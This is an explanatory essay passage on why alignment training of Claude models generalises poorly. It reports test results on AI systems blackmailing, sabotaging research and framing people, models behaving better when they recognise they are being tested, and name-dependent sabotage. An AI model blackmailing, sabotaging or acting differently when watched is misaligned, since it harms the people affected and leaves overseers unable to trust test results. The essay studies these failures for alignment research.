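In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy for blackmail, which was to train the model on similar dilemmas. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI system could reach its goal by unethical means, kept the responses in which it refused, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on those responses. The table shows how often the model misbehaved in three tests, which gave it opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a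 word.

| Additional training | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning as well | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

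Training on dilemmas similar to those in the tests improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Training on the much smaller set of advice examples worked as well on the tests and gave the best overall result on the audits. These examples look quite unlike the tests because the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it.

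The quality of the reasoning mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely lower than with no additional training.

A deployed model showed the same weakness. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives another reason to doubt Sonnet 4.5's test results. The model had become better at recognising tests, and its measured misalignment had fallen to 0%. When researchers partly suppressed its internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

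Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". According to Lindsey, attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Explanation or new label?

Attributing a model's failure in the audits to poor generalisation from its training only restates the result. A shortcut explains the failure only if someone can name the feature and show that the model's behaviour depends on it.

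Suppressing the representation of being tested is an experiment of that kind. Signs of a test are a plausible shortcut because they accompany good behaviour in the tests but may be absent in real use. The change in Sonnet 4.5's behaviour supports this explanation, and the experiment could have produced a different result. But editing a network's internal activity may have more than one effect, as in the experiments with artificially altered X-rays. The result also doesn't show that training on dilemmas taught the model to recognise tests.

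Kutasov and colleagues tested another possible feature by changing the AI system's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the system was not named Claude. A name should not affect whether sabotage is acceptable, so some of the good behaviour depended on an irrelevant detail. But the model still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so the name explains only part of the failure.

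The format of the safety training may have been another shortcut. If the model learned to behave well mainly in plain chats, giving it tools would remove a familiar cue. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to existing training conversations, without changing the users' requests or making the tools useful. This is like adding photographs of cows on sand to an image classifier's training data. Misbehaviour in the dilemmas then fell faster during training. Because the researchers changed the tools and the background instructions together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

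The researchers' own explanation is closer to underspecification. They argue that the safety training did not cover the dilemmas, so the model fell back on expectations about AI systems that it had formed in pretraining. In the terms used for classifiers, the training examples were consistent with several kinds of behaviour in new situations, and an inductive bias from pretraining determined which one the model showed. They tested this by trying to change the bias. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

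This is good evidence that earlier training affects the outcome, but it doesn't show that pretraining caused the original failure, because stories about good behaviour might help whatever the cause was. A more direct test of underspecification would be to repeat the same safety training with many random seeds, select the copies that score equally on the dilemmas, and compare them on the audits.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a more specific account of the bias a model inherits from pretraining. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. This would explain why a story about an admirable AI system could affect a model's behaviour in an unrelated dilemma. Neither shortcut learning nor underspecification would have given anyone a reason to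 try stories in particular.

About two and a half months before Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Marks and colleagues recommended adding positive examples of AI systems to training data. This was not an independent forecast, because Marks and Olah worked on both projects and Anthropic had been using the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* since Claude Opus 4.5.

Finding the feature behind a failure may also become harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so investigators will learn less from reading what a model writes. Lindsey's team therefore examines a model's internal activity to trace the causes of past misbehaviour and to anticipate how training will shape the model.

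### The case that scale and broad data remove shortcuts

Many of the older shortcuts came from how particular datasets were built. BERT's reliance on "not", for example, came from the arguments on which Niven and Kao fine-tuned it. A model that attempts the same items from instructions alone can't have learned the shortcut this way, unless it saw those items or similar ones in pretraining. Broad data also contain more exceptions, so a rule that works only in one dataset helps the model less during training.

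Some of the results above support this view. On prompts that Shaib and colleagues had paraphrased, accuracy rose from 53% in the smallest OLMo-2 model to 84% in the largest. On a task of judging how two sentences relate, Llama 4 was right for 84% of the altered familiar prompts and 81% of the altered unfamiliar ones, although Shaib and colleagues suspect it had memorised the answers. OODSelect found that chest X-ray classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on selected images, but general-purpose vision-language models did not show this reversal.

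The strongest recent evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each agent worked on one problem and tried to improve scores on several public tests at once without harming the model's general abilities. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

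This looks like the opposite of what happened when Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on artificial dilemmas. One possible reason is that when results have to improve on several tests together, it is harder to succeed through the quirks of any one of them. Another is that the two projects required different amounts of generalisation. A method that reduces deception in one test may well reduce it in another, while training against blackmail and sabotage would have to improve many other kinds of behaviour to affect a broad audit.

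Scale helps less when a shortcut reflects a real pattern in the world. More training text will not remove the association between surnames and birthplaces, because the association is real. A larger model may have learned about more individuals and so guess less often, but it will still be asked about people who do not appear in its training data. In Shaib and colleagues' experiment, larger models were also not reliably better at handling paraphrases that used a pattern from another subject area. Accuracy was 44% for the smallest model, 63% for the middle one and 50% for the largest. All three are small by current standards, and the researchers did not test models trained to reason step by step, so the results do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.
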